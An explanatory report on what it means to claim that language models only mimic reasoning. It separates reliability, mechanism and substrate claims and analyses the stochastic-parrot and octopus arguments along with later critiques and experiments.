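# What claims that language models only mimic reasoning actually assert

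## What language models do and what "only mimics reasoning" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing which pieces of text are likely to come next and adding one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer questions, write software and solve competition mathematics problems, often with working that reads like a person thinking aloud. People disagree about whether any of this is reasoning. Critics have said that the models are parrots, that they match patterns, and that their thinking is an illusion. In this report, a *mimicry claim* is any statement that a language model only imitates, simulates or gives the appearance of reasoning or understanding. Mimicry claims sound alike, but the people who make them may have different complaints in mind, and evidence that answers one complaint may not address another.

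### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or weight. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce a measure of error.

The network works on *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *next-token prediction* it takes the tokens so far and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next:

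$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

For instance, a model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To write more than one token, the program picks a token, appends it to the passage and runs the network again on the result. It may always pick the most probable token, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers.

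*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the network practises predicting the next token in websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Developers then train the base model further, usually starting with example questions and good answers. Next comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a version in which the scores reflect what human judges prefer from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which they come from a check on correctness. The second version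 suits mathematics and programming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the usual checks: a program that compares answers, a compiler, a set of software tests, and a proof checker. These checks reward a model for being right, whatever text leads to the answer, while pretraining rewards it for matching what people wrote.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that large models did better at arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol puzzles when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. Writing the steps could help because they become part of the model's input. To answer "17 × 24" at once, a model has to get the first digit of 408 from a single run of the network. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it has both numbers available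 when it adds them. According to Millière and Buckner, chains of thought let models solve a larger class of problems, including some with many dependent steps that a single run cannot handle.

A *reasoning model* is a language model that has been further trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as the first. They say training often begins with step-by-step solutions by human authors, which the model learns to reproduce. This stage is literally imitation, but the next is less obviously so. The model writes several attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, each with its own chain of thought, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes text like the successful attempts more probable. In the simplest version, nobody grades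 the steps. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, report that long chains of thought learned on checkable problems generalise poorly to open-ended tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then explains how each line fits, claiming among other things that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model goes through the lines, proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them, and chooses the coffee bean. This looks like reasoning, but whether it is depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on how one defines the word.

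### What counts as reasoning

Here, reasoning means moving from premises to a conclusion by steps that depend on what follows from what. Someone who knows that the library closes at six on Fridays, and that today is Friday, can conclude that it closes at six today. Someone else might say "six" because that is the word they have most often heard after "the library closes at". Both are right, but only the first has reasoned. On a Saturday, the second person would still say "six", while the first could no longer conclude it from the Friday closing time.

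Researchers also define "reasoning" in other ways, some of them loose. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) surveyed the word's use in language-processing research. He found that one influential review, by Huang and Chang, defines reasoning as thinking "in a logical and systematic way" but later admits an informal kind that relies on intuition and experience. He concludes that nobody can tell what is meant. He also complains that "reasoning" in this field has come to describe the format of a model's output rather than a logical process that produces it.

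Philosophers define reasoning more carefully but are no closer to agreement. Millière and Buckner order philosophical accounts of reasoning by how demanding they are. Paul Boghossian's is among the most demanding, because it requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion. On accounts like this a reasoner needs beliefs, so if language models have no beliefs, they do not reason, whatever their test scores. Nicholas Shea's distinction demands less. It separates transitions that depend on their particular content, as when a model has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from transitions that apply one procedure whatever the content, such as concluding "B" from "if A then B" and "A", for any A and B. Buckner's own account demands still less, so that it can include animals without language. It accepts rules of thumb and judgements of similarity as reasoning,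 provided that the procedure responds to structure, generalises, and does more than replay memorised input-output pairs.

Kempt and Lavie require less than any of these. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and it can be purely behavioural. So the same model might reason by their standard but not by Boghossian's, even if both sides agree on every fact about it. The working sense above is closest to Shea's distinction and leaves open whether a reasoner needs beliefs or a brain.

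### Three adding machines

Addition is a simpler case, because everyone agrees on what the right answers are. Take three adding machines.

The *slipping machine* adds column by column and carries, the method children learn at school, but its carrying mechanism is worn. It is reliable for numbers of up to six digits and often wrong for numbers of twenty. The *table machine* looks up each answer and does no arithmetic. Its table has 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, so given 47 and 38, it finds the entry and displays 85. It is always right for these pairs, but it has no entry for 100 + 1 and displays nothing. The *chip machine* runs the school method on an electronic chip and gets every sum that fits in its memory right.

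One could say that each of them only mimics adding. For the slipping machine, this means that its answers are too often wrong. This is a *reliability claim*, a claim that the system gives wrong answers under stated conditions. For a language model, those conditions might be reworded, unfamiliar or longer problems. Checking the machine's sums will confirm or refute the claim, and a new carrying mechanism would make it no longer true.

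When said of the table machine, "only mimics reasoning" is a *mechanism claim*, a claim about how a system reaches its answers. It might assert, for instance, that the system uses shallow heuristics instead of a general procedure. A shallow heuristic is a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases by using features that do not determine the answer in general. For example, the rule "the total has as many digits as the longer number" holds for 47 + 21 but fails for 47 + 81. A perfect score on sums within the table does not rebut the mechanism claim, because the machine can get that score by looking up the answers.

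In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a talking version of the table machine, a device that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a huge store of possible exchanges. Real language models don't work this way. They memorise some passages word for word, but as Millière and Buckner point out, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and they can memorise only so much. A serious mechanism claim about them therefore has to describe something between the table and the school method, such as filling in between memorised examples that resemble the problem.

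Both complaints fail against the chip machine, because its answers are right and it uses the method schools teach. Anyone who still calls it a mimic must be objecting to the kind of physical system it is. This is a *substrate claim*, which says that a system of this physical kind cannot reason (or here, add), however well it performs and whatever it computes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes such a view, called "weak AI", on which computers only simulate thought and even their calculation is "as-if" calculation.

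Either claim can be true while the other is false. The slipping machine gets wrong answers even though it uses the right method, and the table machine uses the wrong method but gets right answers as long as nobody asks about larger numbers. The pattern of errors can still be evidence about the method. If a machine is always right for numbers up to 99 and gives no answer from 100 onwards, it probably contains a table, but a count of its mistakes alone would not suggest that.

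### Simulating a thing and being one

Much of the argument over the chip machine depends on what "simulate" means. To simulate a process is to represent how it goes, typically by computing its successive states, whereas an instance of a process is an actual case of it. A weather program can compute a storm down to the rainfall on each street without producing any rain, so it simulates a storm but is not an instance of one.

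John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room argument, held that simulating understanding isn't understanding, just as simulated rain isn't wet. Kempt and Lavie, by contrast, hold that imitating the steps people take to think through a problem can itself be a way of reasoning. Both sides could accept the same description of what the computer does.

### Mimicry claims since 2020

The current claims began with meaning and moved on to reasoning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (July 2020), Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey. In passing, they also called models' apparent reasoning a mirage in some cases, citing a 2019 experiment in which a model's success at judging arguments fell to chance once researchers removed telltale word cues.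 Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), where their main worry was again about meaning. By 2023 and 2024 the usual charge was "pattern matching". Millière and Buckner count Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) among the critics who attribute the models' success to memorisation and shallow patterns, and Højer cites Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) for the objection that irrelevant changes to a problem change a model's answer. The criticism extended to reasoning models in 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues titled a paper about them *The Illusion of Thinking*. In December of that year, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* traced the appearance of reasoning to word statistics, as when a model goes from "smoke" to "fire" because the two words often occur together. In January 2026 Kempt and Lavie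 replied to these criticisms that the parrot had been a fair picture of earlier models but no longer fits the ones that write out their reasoning.

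## How to tell which claim a sentence makes

The three complaints about the adding machines are easy to tell apart because anyone can open the machines and check their sums. It's harder to tell which complaint someone is making with a sentence such as "it only mimics reasoning", and the speaker may not have decided. Five steps usually make it clear. The reader finds the word that the speaker says doesn't apply to the system, finds what the speaker contrasts with mimicry, works out which systems the sentence covers, asks what would make the speaker withdraw it, and rewrites it so that some finding could count against it. A reader who can't ask the speaker has to look for the answers in the rest of the text.

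### The word, the contrast and the scope

The first step is to find the word that the speaker denies. It is usually "reasoning", "understanding", "thinking" or "meaning", which mean different things. Someone can grant that a model solves logic puzzles by valid steps and still deny that it knows what its words mean, which is closer to Bender and Koller's complaint. Similarly, the neurobiologist Gilestro notes in *The Mimicry Trap* that a sceptic may accept that a system solves problems but deny that it is an autonomous agent. "Thinking" is especially ambiguous, because people also use it for conscious experience. If a speaker says that a chatbot doesn't think because it feels nothing, a high score in mathematics is irrelevant to that claim. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that one can sometimes credit a model with knowledge or beliefs, in an undemanding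 sense, but that consciousness calls for much more caution.

The second step is to ask what the sentence contrasts mimicry with. Sometimes this is clear. *The Hollow Heart of AI* (Lisikh, 2025) describes ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching phrases. When a user typed that they needed some help, ELIZA put "some help" into a stock question about what getting it would mean to them. The contrast here is with working out what the user meant, and anyone who reads the program can see that it doesn't do this. The contrast is less clear for a language model. It might be with following rules of logic, keeping track of how the world is, being conscious, or being committed to what it says.

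It helps to apply the same contrast to people. If a reasoner must never answer from a familiar pattern, people are mimics too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often say two, although the story is about Noah. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. Hardly anyone concludes from this mistake that people cannot reason, so it can't show on its own that models cannot.

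The third step is to identify the claim's scope, which could be one model at one date, all language models, or all computers. Even "language model" is ambiguous. Gilestro counts five things people call language models: base models, models trained for chat, systems that use tools, people and a model working together, and commercial products that contain several of these. A base model can't look up today's weather, but a product with a web browser can. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* steps back from the "stochastic parrot" description specifically for agentic systems, which carry out tasks through a series of actions.

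Other writers make much broader claims. Cheng (2025), in *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, says language models can never truly reason, because of their "essential limitations". This claim covers all present and future language models, but not other programs. The editor who introduces Neuburger's *Do AI Models Think?* (2025) says chatbots fake thinking, but allows that some other class of AI model might reason.

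Claims with the same scope can also differ in strength. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort objections to the idea that computers could be conscious by how much each would establish. An objection might undercut the theory that the right computation is enough for consciousness but leave conscious computers possible. It might instead make them improbable or rule them out. Claims about reasoning vary in the same way. "Nobody has shown that it reasons", "it probably doesn't" and "it can't" need different evidence, and one clear case of a model reasoning would refute only "it can't" outright.

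### Three questions for the speaker

The fourth step is to put three questions to the speaker, in this order:

1. Suppose the system stopped failing. Would you withdraw the claim?
2. Suppose its inner procedure also proved to be general, so that it works for any problem of the kind. Would you withdraw the claim then?
3. If not, would you withdraw it if the same procedure ran in living tissue?

| The system stops failing | Its procedure proves general | The same procedure runs in living tissue | Kind of claim |
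|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws | (no need to ask) | (no need to ask) | Reliability claim |
| Keeps | Withdraws | (no need to ask) | Mechanism claim |
| Keeps | Keeps | Withdraws | Substrate claim |
| Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | None of these: a complaint about something else, or a sentence that no finding could touch |
| Answers differently each time | | | No settled claim yet |

The questions go from what a system does, to how it does it, to what it is made of. Campero and colleagues put objections about consciousness in a similar order, which they take from the vision scientist David Marr. He distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure.

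The first question can easily be misread, because many critics cite failures as evidence for something else. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. If a model had some capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough, so a failure at one of them should make us less confident that it has the capacity. They compare this to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor may suspect that the student has memorised the answers, which is a mechanism claim even though the evidence for it consists entirely of wrong answers.

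One way to separate the two claims is to ask whether the speaker would be satisfied if the system stopped failing because somebody gave it a bigger table. A speaker who only wanted right answers would be, but the tutor would not. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argues against entrusting global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic, and criticizes current systems for failing at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A bigger table might be enough to run infrastructure if it covered every case that could arise, so this is mostly a reliability claim.

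Failures can also be poor evidence about reasoning. Some models miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. They compare this to a limit of perception. The miscount shows that the model gets such questions wrong, but it is hardly evidence about how the model reasons.

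They also describe an "etiological strategy", which uses the causes of a model's behaviour to argue against crediting it with a mind. Someone might say, for example, that a chatbot sounds sad only because it learned from sad people's writing. The three questions sort the conclusions people argue for, and the robustness and etiological strategies are ways of arguing for them. A critic can reach the same mechanism claim from a model's failures or from the way its developers trained it.

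### Rewriting the sentence

The last step is to rewrite the sentence so that it specifies the system, the tasks, and a finding that would count against it. Neuburger opens his essay with a remark by Arnaud Bertrand that AI can't solve a problem that no human has solved before. One original solution would refute this, but the remark needs a limit on what counts as a problem. If someone picks two thirty-digit numbers at random, probably nobody has ever added them before, and Bertrand presumably doesn't mean problems like that. A better version might be "No language model available in June 2025 can solve an open problem in mathematics unless a person supplies the main idea." One could then look for a counterexample.

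Gilestro calls a demanding version of this step the concession test. He asks the sceptic to imagine that models keep improving as they have for five years, until they match or exceed human experts on unfamiliar problems, and to say when their performance would stop being mimicry. The sceptic must name a test that someone could run and measure, and must fix it before the results come in. Passing the same test must also count in favour of a person or an animal.

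This works well for reliability claims and mechanism claims. It works less well for substrate claims, because Gilestro treats an argument as defective whenever its conclusion follows from what the entity is, regardless of what it does, and that would rule out every substrate claim in advance. The view that reasoning needs living tissue may well be wrong, but people can still argue about it, for instance by asking what the tissue contributes that a chip could not. Gilestro asks critics to say which extra property they require and why it belongs to intelligence and not to something else, such as consciousness. So a rewritten substrate claim should name that property. The speaker can't present the claim as something that test results have shown.

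### An opinion piece, taken apart

The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, published a shortened version of the essay that describes ELIZA. In it, Lisikh, an IT manager, calls language models "supercharged autocomplete engines" and advises readers to stop waiting for the parrot to do philosophy, because it never will. He denies that they think, know, reason, understand or seek truth. He draws his clearest contrast by saying that a conclusion deserves trust only if someone reached it by deduction or by observing the world, and that language models do neither.

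"Never will" sounds like a substrate claim, but the scope shows that it isn't one. He lists four other approaches to AI that aim at "authentic thinking", among them symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit logical rules. All four run on computers. In the longer essay he adds that there is no conceptual reason why AI in general can't become more intelligent. What remains is a mixture of four claims:

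- Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, for example by inventing court cases. This is a reliability claim. One could test whether a named chatbot, answering legal questions without a search tool, cites a nonexistent case in at least one answer out of ten. A lower rate would count against that version.
- Language models guess from statistics and apply no rules of logic. This is a mechanism claim. Rewritten, it could say that a model's answer to a deduction problem depends on which words usually occur together and not on the form of the argument. Correct deductions about invented words would count against it. Finding a part of the network that applies one rule whatever the words are would count more heavily.
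- Language models have no access to reality and can't check the weather. This is close to a *grounding claim*, a claim that the system's words are not connected to anything outside language. Giving the model a weather service would answer the complaint about checking, but he says that such tools leave the underlying architecture as it was.
- A true answer isn't trustworthy unless deduction or observation produced it. This is a claim about knowledge, and no experiment on a language model could refute it. He allows in the longer essay that ships navigate by charts, which their crews take on authority, so by "trustworthy" he seems to mean "guaranteed".

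The three questions now have fairly clear answers. If language models stopped making mistakes, he would keep the claim, because he rejects the idea that only true output matters. If they were found to apply general rules of logic, he would have to give up his main argument, since he accepts symbolic AI as a possible route to thinking. He might still insist that thinking requires contact with the world. So the article mainly makes a mechanism claim, supported by the invented court cases, and adds a grounding claim. Replying that newer models invent fewer cases answers only the reliability claim.

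The procedure also shows where he has not settled what he means. He says that language models produce true answers "by coincidence". Taken literally, this implies that they would answer new questions correctly about as often as a lucky guesser would. But he also says that they are usually right about well-established facts, because the right answers are so common in their training data. Those answers are not right by coincidence, so he must mean that nothing in the way the models produce answers aims at truth. Near the end of the article he says that language models handle reasoning and planning "only primitively or not at all", which leaves open whether they reason, since primitive reasoning is still reasoning.

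His description of agentic AI raises a similar problem. In the article, agentic AI is a system that has a goal, gets feedback, and improves by trial and error. Reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics problems also gives a language model feedback on its attempts. In the longer essay, he ties agentic AI to robotics and direct contact with reality. If that contact is what makes the difference, his real objection to the mathematics training is that it involves no contact with the world.

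### Seven versions of one slogan

The researcher David Manheim published a finer classification, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, on the discussion site LessWrong in March 2026. It distinguishes seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot" and judges whether each is still tenable. The last column of the table shows where each claim would go under the procedure above.

| Version | What it asserts | Verdict of Manheim | Kind of claim |
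|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models only chain tokens together by how often one follows another | Dead, and never alive | Mechanism |
| Optimization-artifact | Their competence is brittle pattern matching and collapses on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead | Reliability and mechanism |
| Unreasoning | Their inner process is of the wrong type for reasoning | Ill or dead | Mechanism |
| Frozen | They cannot genuinely update beliefs | Dead | Updating |
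| Teleological | They have no genuine goals | Ill | Goals |
| Social normative | They cannot answer for what they say | Caged and unkillable | Social standing |
| Spiritual | They lack an ingredient that no computation supplies, such as a soul | Unkillable | Substrate, or beyond any finding |

Manheim's main point is that critics who disagree with one another share one slogan. He calls this a "conflationary alliance", a term he borrows from Andrew Critch. One person says "stochastic parrot" because they think the models are simple, another because they want somebody to be accountable for what the models produce. They would give different advice, and different evidence would change their minds. Manheim says the shared slogan lets a critic who has lost the argument over one version move to another without admitting it. The journalist Singal (2026), in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate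 Less Stupid*, makes the same complaint about slogans in politics. He praises the list because it gives the next person something definite to dispute, including its verdicts.

The verdicts are easier to dispute than the sorting. Manheim calls the unreasoning version ill or dead because models generalise more and more robustly and researchers have found structure inside them. But he also says that it could survive for someone with specific views about which inner process reasoning requires, and that some forms of it are impossible to refute. Whether the version is dead therefore depends on which process the critic names. A critic who names one, sees researchers find it in a model, and then asks for another has moved from the second row of the answer table to the fourth.

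A commenter under the post offered three corrections. The parrot paper doesn't equate language models with Markov chains, though the Markovian version attributes that view to it. The paper describes large steps from older models, which counted short runs of words, to current ones. It makes the weaker claim that a model with only pretraining predicts the next token from the preceding ones, which the commenter thinks is correct. The list also leaves out grounding in the physical world, which matters a good deal in Bender and Koller's paper.

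The commenter's other correction applies to all seven versions. A critic can make a descriptive claim, such as that only speakers who share a social world ever come to understand language. A model that understood language without sharing a social world would refute that claim. Or the critic can make a prescriptive claim, which defines using language so that nothing a model does will count. The two claims may be worded identically, but readers can tell them apart by trying to rewrite the sentence to include a finding, because a prescriptive claim has none to include.

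### What the three kinds leave over

Some speakers keep their claim after all three questions and still have a specific complaint, usually about grounding, goals, updating or social standing. Each of these needs a further question.

One can test whether a claim is about grounding by asking whether the speaker would withdraw it if the system had cameras and hands. The worry about grounding goes back to Stevan Harnad's observation that a dictionary alone can't teach anyone what words mean, because each entry leads only to more words. A model that learns from text alone seems to be in the same position. But Millière and Buckner describe philosophers who think that text may be enough for words to refer to things. On their view, a name refers to a thing through a chain of uses going back to when somebody first named it, and a model could join the chain by learning the name from people's writing.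 Cameras aren't needed on this view, and they may not be enough to satisfy a speaker who rejects it.

Some critics object that reasoning requires a purpose and that a program has no purposes of its own. Their claim can be tested if a system would meet their standard by keeping to a goal through a long task and changing its plan when the first one failed. Manheim thinks that reasoning models already refute the claim, because they work towards intermediate goals. If a critic answers that such goals don't count because people put them there, no behaviour will settle the matter.

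The complaint about updating is based on the fact that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. But if a user mentions during a conversation that the library now closes at eight on Fridays, the model can use that in its next answers without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some critics say it only simulates a change of belief. A reader can ask whether these critics would withdraw the claim if the weights changed too. Manheim points out that updating is independent of the other complaints, since a system could reason well and have goals with fixed weights, and another could change its weights constantly and reason badly.

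The claim that models lack the social standing to reason is harder to test. Some philosophers think that to reason is to give reasons to other people and be answerable for them. On this view, a system whose arguments never contained a mistake would still not reason if nobody could hold it accountable for them. The test is whether the speaker would withdraw the claim if people started to hold such systems to account. Manheim objects that the view shows at most that models can't occupy the role of a reasoner, which leaves open whether they can reason. His objection assumes that something could have the ability to reason without occupying that role, which the philosophers deny. He concedes that the argument holds for anyone who considers accountability part of reasoning.

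### How the procedure can fail

Some speakers say they would withdraw the claim if a model passed some test, then keep it when one passes. This may be evasion, or a reasonable response to learning that the test questions were in the training data. Gilestro, who is hard on sceptics, agrees that a single change of criterion can be reasonable, and treats it as a bad sign only when it is part of a wider pattern. It helps to ask what the speaker learned that made the test look worse. It also matters whether one person changed their mind or two people disagreed, because "the critics" can seem to change their criterion when no individual critic has.

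Other speakers don't mean to state a hypothesis. Someone who says "It's a parrot" may be telling a colleague to check the references before sending a report, which can be good advice even if the model reasons. Bender, who helped to coin "stochastic parrot", denies that the phrase is a hypothesis. Before rewriting a metaphor as a testable claim, it helps to ask what the speaker wanted people to do, because the speaker might reject the rewritten claim.

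A reader can also go wrong by choosing the interpretation that is easiest to refute. Someone who takes "never will" in the Western Standard article to mean that living tissue has a special power can dismiss the article without considering what it says about logic. According to the commenter, Manheim made a similar mistake with the Markovian parrot. The best way to avoid this mistake is to check the rest of the text, such as the article's list of other AI approaches. A speaker may rely on a substrate premise without stating it, for example in a comparison with a simulated storm, but the reader needs some evidence of it in what the speaker says. If two interpretations fit the text equally well, it is better to answer the one that is harder to refute.

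## What "stochastic parrot" asserts

"Stochastic parrot" is probably the best-known mimicry claim, and most people who use it quote only those two words. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase ends a long sentence in the 2021 paper that Bender and Gebru wrote with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"). That sentence and the passage leading up to it contain three claims, about how language models produce text, what the models lack, and the people who read the results. A reader can accept any of these and reject the others.

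### The sentence, clause by clause

The sentence is about "an LM", which "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines as a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. This definition covers older programs that predict each word from the few words before it, Google's BERT, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Whether it covers today's chatbots is less clear, because they have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

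"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how probably they combine. Linguistic forms are the observable parts of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. The strength of this claim about method depends on how long the sequences are. If they are single tokens, almost any text fits the description, including a novel written by a person. If they are whole phrases from the training data, the claim is much stronger, and a model that regularly wrote sentences without such phrases would refute it. "Haphazardly" is also hard to reconcile with the probabilities, which make some combinations far more likely than others. Perhaps the word means that nothing in the process aims at saying something true or useful.

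"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" adds that the model does all this "without any reference to meaning". Earlier in the same paragraph, it says that a language model's text is not grounded in a communicative intent (something the speaker wants to get across), a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. The paper argues that the text can't be grounded in these because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. This is a reason to doubt that the model has intents or keeps track of its reader, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has a model of the world. Someone could learn a good deal about a city's layout from its bus timetables without anyone sharing a thought with them.

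Developers can put a language model inside a larger system that steers its style or topic, but "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies in a footnote that this steering amounts to communicative intent. It suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. But a company could become accountable by accepting legal liability, without changing the program. So part of what the paper says models lack seems to be social standing, which no experiment on the model could find.

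The sentence starts with a claim about readers, contrasting what a model does with how its output seems. When people read, they build a partial picture of who wrote the text and what that person meant, even when nobody wrote it. As an example of convincing output, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reprints a passage in which GPT-3 gives the leader of a Russian mercenary group a long and detailed career. The paper also describes the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so it was easy to take it for what he had meant. Because this claim is about people, it could be true even if language models understood everything they produced.

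### Why text alone is supposed to be insufficient

The parrot paper's claim about meaning relies on an argument that Bender and Koller published the year before. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute behind that argument began with a blog post and a response, which set off a long discussion on Twitter in 2018.

Bender and Koller write their definition of meaning as a formula:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

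Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains every pair $(e, i)$ where a speaker can use $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding an expression means getting from $e$ to $i$. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside a coat flap. Intents are about something outside language, which need not be physical. Bender and Koller count bank accounts, computer file systems and worlds that exist only in the speaker's mind among these things.

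Their argument has four steps:

1. To learn what expressions mean, a learner must learn how they relate to something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text gets nothing but expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what expressions mean.

Step 1 follows from the definition, and step 2 describes the training. Most of the disagreement is over step 3. Bender and Koller intend it as a matter of principle, so in their view more training text would make no difference.

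They support it with two shorter thought experiments. In one, a language model trains on all the correct Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does, and then has to run a program and give its output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, but say this is the point because the unfairness comes from what the training left out.

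They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up sound distinctions in Mandarin from short sessions with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These studies support a slightly different conclusion, because television shows things as well as naming them. The children lacked someone to interact with. If the comparison with children is a good one, adding pictures to a model's training wouldn't be enough either.

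### The octopus

The best-known part of the paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually can predict how B will reply to A. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

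O handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O has noticed that B used to send praise when A talked about ropes and nails, so it replies that the idea is cool. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that someone has read her instructions. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O has no idea what she means, and it would fail to pass for B if the bear didn't eat A before she noticed.

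Bender and Koller draw two separate conclusions. The first is that O doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The second is that O's replies will eventually reveal that it doesn't understand. They differ from Searle on the second. In his Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, so well that nobody outside can tell. Searle assumes perfect performance and denies that it involves understanding, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

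Their reason is that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This treats O as a table machine. A learner that found general rules in the messages could answer some it had never seen, much as the school method gives sums nobody has worked out before. The infinite number of messages doesn't show that O couldn't find such rules, so the argument needs another reason.

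### The predictions of 2020

Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Prompted with "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten and five on different attempts, and once began a story without giving a number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

This prediction failed almost at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers when its prompt included a few examples. But Bender and Koller's theory never required the prediction, because people have written "three plus five equals eight" so many times that a system could learn to complete it from text alone, as a table machine would. The failure does count against their use of GPT-2's wrong sums as a sign that GPT-2 lacked meaning, since those errors went away without the grounding that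 the theory says is necessary.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the plea about the bear. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" With a more helpful prompt, in which a survivalist is about to give advice, it suggested punching the bear with a stick, running to the store and later giving her all of the sticks. They thought GPT-2 did badly because it didn't know what the words meant. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, replies that some models trained only on text can now explain how to build a catapult. Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4, which in 2023 explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, with the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and the laptop on top of them. The example isn't quite decisive, because Gyges says only that the model was "supposedly" trained on text alone, and it may also have had training beyond prediction.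 Still, A needed advice in words, and systems that learned mostly from words now give good advice of this kind, so the claim that O's replies must eventually expose it looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

The other conclusion has held up better, partly because it is hard to test. A model that takes only text as input cannot point to a coconut, but this may show only that it lacks visual input. The Java experiment has hardly been possible to run as described, because real collections of code include tests that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller acknowledged this and said that a learner able to interpret such tests would have partial grounding.

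An experiment by Patel and Pavlick comes closer to the disputed step. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, describes how they tested GPT-3, which had processed only text. After seeing a few examples that linked the names of reds to the three-number codes computers use for colours, GPT-3 could work out which codes went with blues. Patel and Pavlick repeated the test with the whole set of colours rotated, so that GPT-3 could not simply recall codes from its training data. GPT-3 also learned words for directions from a few small grids of numbers, and after seeing only examples of north and east it could answer questions about south and west.

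GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the colour words are related, and a few links were then enough to place the others. This suggests that forms can supply much of the structure and leave little for anything else to add, whereas Bender and Koller had called it "hopeless" to reconstruct what people mean from forms alone. They could reasonably answer that the links are themselves grounding data, and that a code for blue is only more text, since GPT-3 never saw a colour.

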